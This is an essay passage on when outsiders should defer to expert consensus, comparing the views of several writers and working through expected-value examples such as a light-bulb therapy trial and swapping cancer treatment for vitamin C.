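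Lewis thinks even the best contrarians are right more often than chance but less than half the time. He compares them to venture capitalists, who expect most of their investments to fail. Yudkowsky's record looks similar. He lost the Higgs bet, endorsed a theory of obesity that he now considers badly wrong, and tried two unconventional diets that didn't work for him. These are a few cases that he chose to report, so we can't work out his success rate from them, though he deserves credit for reporting the failures.

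### Belief and action

Much of the disagreement is about how to choose the experts. Lewis admits that picking the right group takes some knowledge of the subject, Habryka would pick people by how they reason, and Levy thinks that everyone starts from sources they already trust. An outsider can at least choose the group before finding out what its members think, which makes it harder to pick one that already agrees with them. They can then ask a group in a neighbouring field and lower their confidence if the two disagree. Someone who had asked people who knew about bacteria, as well as people who treated ulcers, would have noticed that they disagreed.

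The writers also differ over whether an outsider can judge a field's incentives. Yudkowsky thinks so, as long as people check their theories against what happens. Levy thinks this takes expertise, and Lewis thinks amateurs usually have the same biases with less knowledge. Measurements help more than stories about motives. Anyone can look up how often company-funded drug reports are unfavourable, or how often a field's findings replicate. Such figures show how far to discount a field's claims, but not which alternative to adopt.

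Separating belief from action resolves some of the dispute. Habryka noted that people usually have time to explore a question and seldom need to answer immediately. A mathematics student who accepts a strange axiom only because others do will learn less than one who challenges it. Lewis agreed, provided the student would still defer if asked for a final answer.

Acting on an unlikely idea can also be sensible. A harmless trial with a fixed cost is worth running when the chance of success is greater than the cost divided by the benefit. The light bulbs cost about $600, so if a cure was worth $6,000 to the couple, the trial made sense at any chance above 10 per cent. Yudkowsky could have expected it to fail and still bought the bulbs. Laboratories that tried the LK-99 recipe could reason the same way.

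Rejecting expert opinion requires more confidence when being wrong does serious harm. Suppose that giving up a standard cancer treatment for vitamin C would shorten a patient's life by 10 years if the specialists are right, and lengthen it by one year if Linus Pauling was right. The patient would need to be more than about 91 per cent sure that the specialists were wrong for the switch to be worthwhile.
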